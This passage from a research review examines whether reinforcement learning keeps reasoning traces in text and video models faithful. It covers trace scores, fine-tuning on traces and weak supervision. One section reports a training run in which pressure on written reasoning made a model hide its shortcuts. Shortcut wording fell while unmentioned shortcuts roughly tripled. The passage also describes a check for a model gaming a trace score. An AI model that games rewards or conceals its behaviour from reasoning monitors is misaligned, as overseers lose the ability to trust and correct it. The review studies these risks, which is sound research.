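The examples suggest why the tasks differed. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and used them to find an intersection. On problems that required several changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan. The model had apparently learned to produce the final grid without writing down the intermediate grids, so the outcome reward did not favor keeping them in the trace.

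### Improving the text traces

The researchers then chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they gave the model a short stage of SFT on traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. The scores at the end of reinforcement learning were approximately:

| Traces used for SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
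| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without SFT to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Both trace scores kept rising during reinforcement learning, whereas consistency fell at this stage in the Video-R2 experiments. The trace scores and consistency measure different properties, so the results don't conflict. The puzzles may also be harder to solve by guessing than multiple-choice questions about a video, which would make the model more likely to keep using the method it had learned.

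Adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward also worked, without any example traces. Rewarding one score generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The rise in the unrewarded score is better evidence than the rise in the rewarded one. The researchers also checked whether the model was gaming SR by repeating the question in its trace, and the gains remained when they removed the repetitions before scoring.

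Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used a similar reward for necessary steps in video, but it brought no such benefit. A written step can affect the answer without making the model rely more on the footage.

### When traces support their answers

The starting point also mattered in another text study, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on very few examples, with wrong answer keys, or with rewards based on the model's own outputs. A judge model decided whether each trace contained the information needed to justify its answer and was logically consistent with that answer.

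A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics, trained on only eight math problems, took 302 steps to come within 1% of its highest reward. Its accuracy on a separate test, MATH-500, rose by 29.7 points in that time. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model needed only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Far fewer of its correct answers had traces that supported them, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing answers.

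Llama also learned from wrong answer keys almost as easily as from correct ones, with nearly the same training reward however many keys the researchers corrupted. Its test accuracy was worse once half the keys were wrong, while Qwen kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. These results are some indirect support for Chen and colleagues' suspicion that noisy answers on SEED-Bench-R1 taught the model to bypass its own reasoning. They also suggest that the damage from noise depends on what the model can already do.

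Rahman and colleagues then tried to repair the Llama model before reinforcement learning. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one version on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning traces, and another on the same problems with only the final solutions. The version with traces reasoned more faithfully and learned more afterwards. It did best when the researchers first trained the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The extra text helped the version without traces much less.

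The results support SFT on good traces, but they don't prove that more faithful reasoning caused the better learning, because SFT may have improved both separately. On science questions, nearly all of the models' traces supported their answers, yet some models learned much less than others, so faithfulness measured this way can't explain every difference in learning.

### The risk of grading what a trace says

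Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Shortcut-related wording fell by 61%, even though signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, shortcut-related wording stayed roughly constant.

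This training changed what the model disclosed but did not stop the behaviour. Rewarding video traces carries a similar risk when the grader sees only text, because training can make the traces look better to the grader while removing signs of a problem that a reader could have noticed.

This doesn't rule out all rewards for reasoning, since better wording alone won't satisfy the CIR reward or Video-CoM's reward for requesting the right frames. Developers who do grade the text can keep a separate test, such as planting a false claim, out of training.

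### What carries over to video

The Apple runs used the same base model, algorithm and kind of reward as many of the video experiments. Consistency fell in those runs too, so its fall in video models doesn't need an explanation specific to video. The test with false openings would also be easy to repeat on video. In the cooking clip, a researcher could start the model's trace with "The cook picks up a salt shaker" and see whether it corrects the claim, follows it, or answers "stirs" without correcting it.

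The text measures need more care when applied to video. A text puzzle states all its facts in the question, so a reader can find a false step by redoing the calculation. In a video trace, the facts come from the model's perception. The model might mistake the spoon for a salt shaker and answer "adds salt". Cutting the trace before that mistake may well change the answer, and GPT-4o-mini could easily infer "adds salt" from what the model wrote. CIR and SR could then both be high, even though the trace describes something that never happened.

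Still images test perception, but the model receives all the evidence at once. A video model can recognize every object and still get the order or timing of events wrong. It can also invent an event between two sampled frames. If it receives the frames at seconds 8 and 12 and writes that the cook adds salt at second 10, those frames may not contradict it, so someone would have to check the original footage.

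The benefit of SFT on good traces may carry over to video, but only if the traces are accurate about the video. In the puzzle experiments, o3-mini received the whole problem, whereas some models that write traces for video training receive only another model's description of the video.
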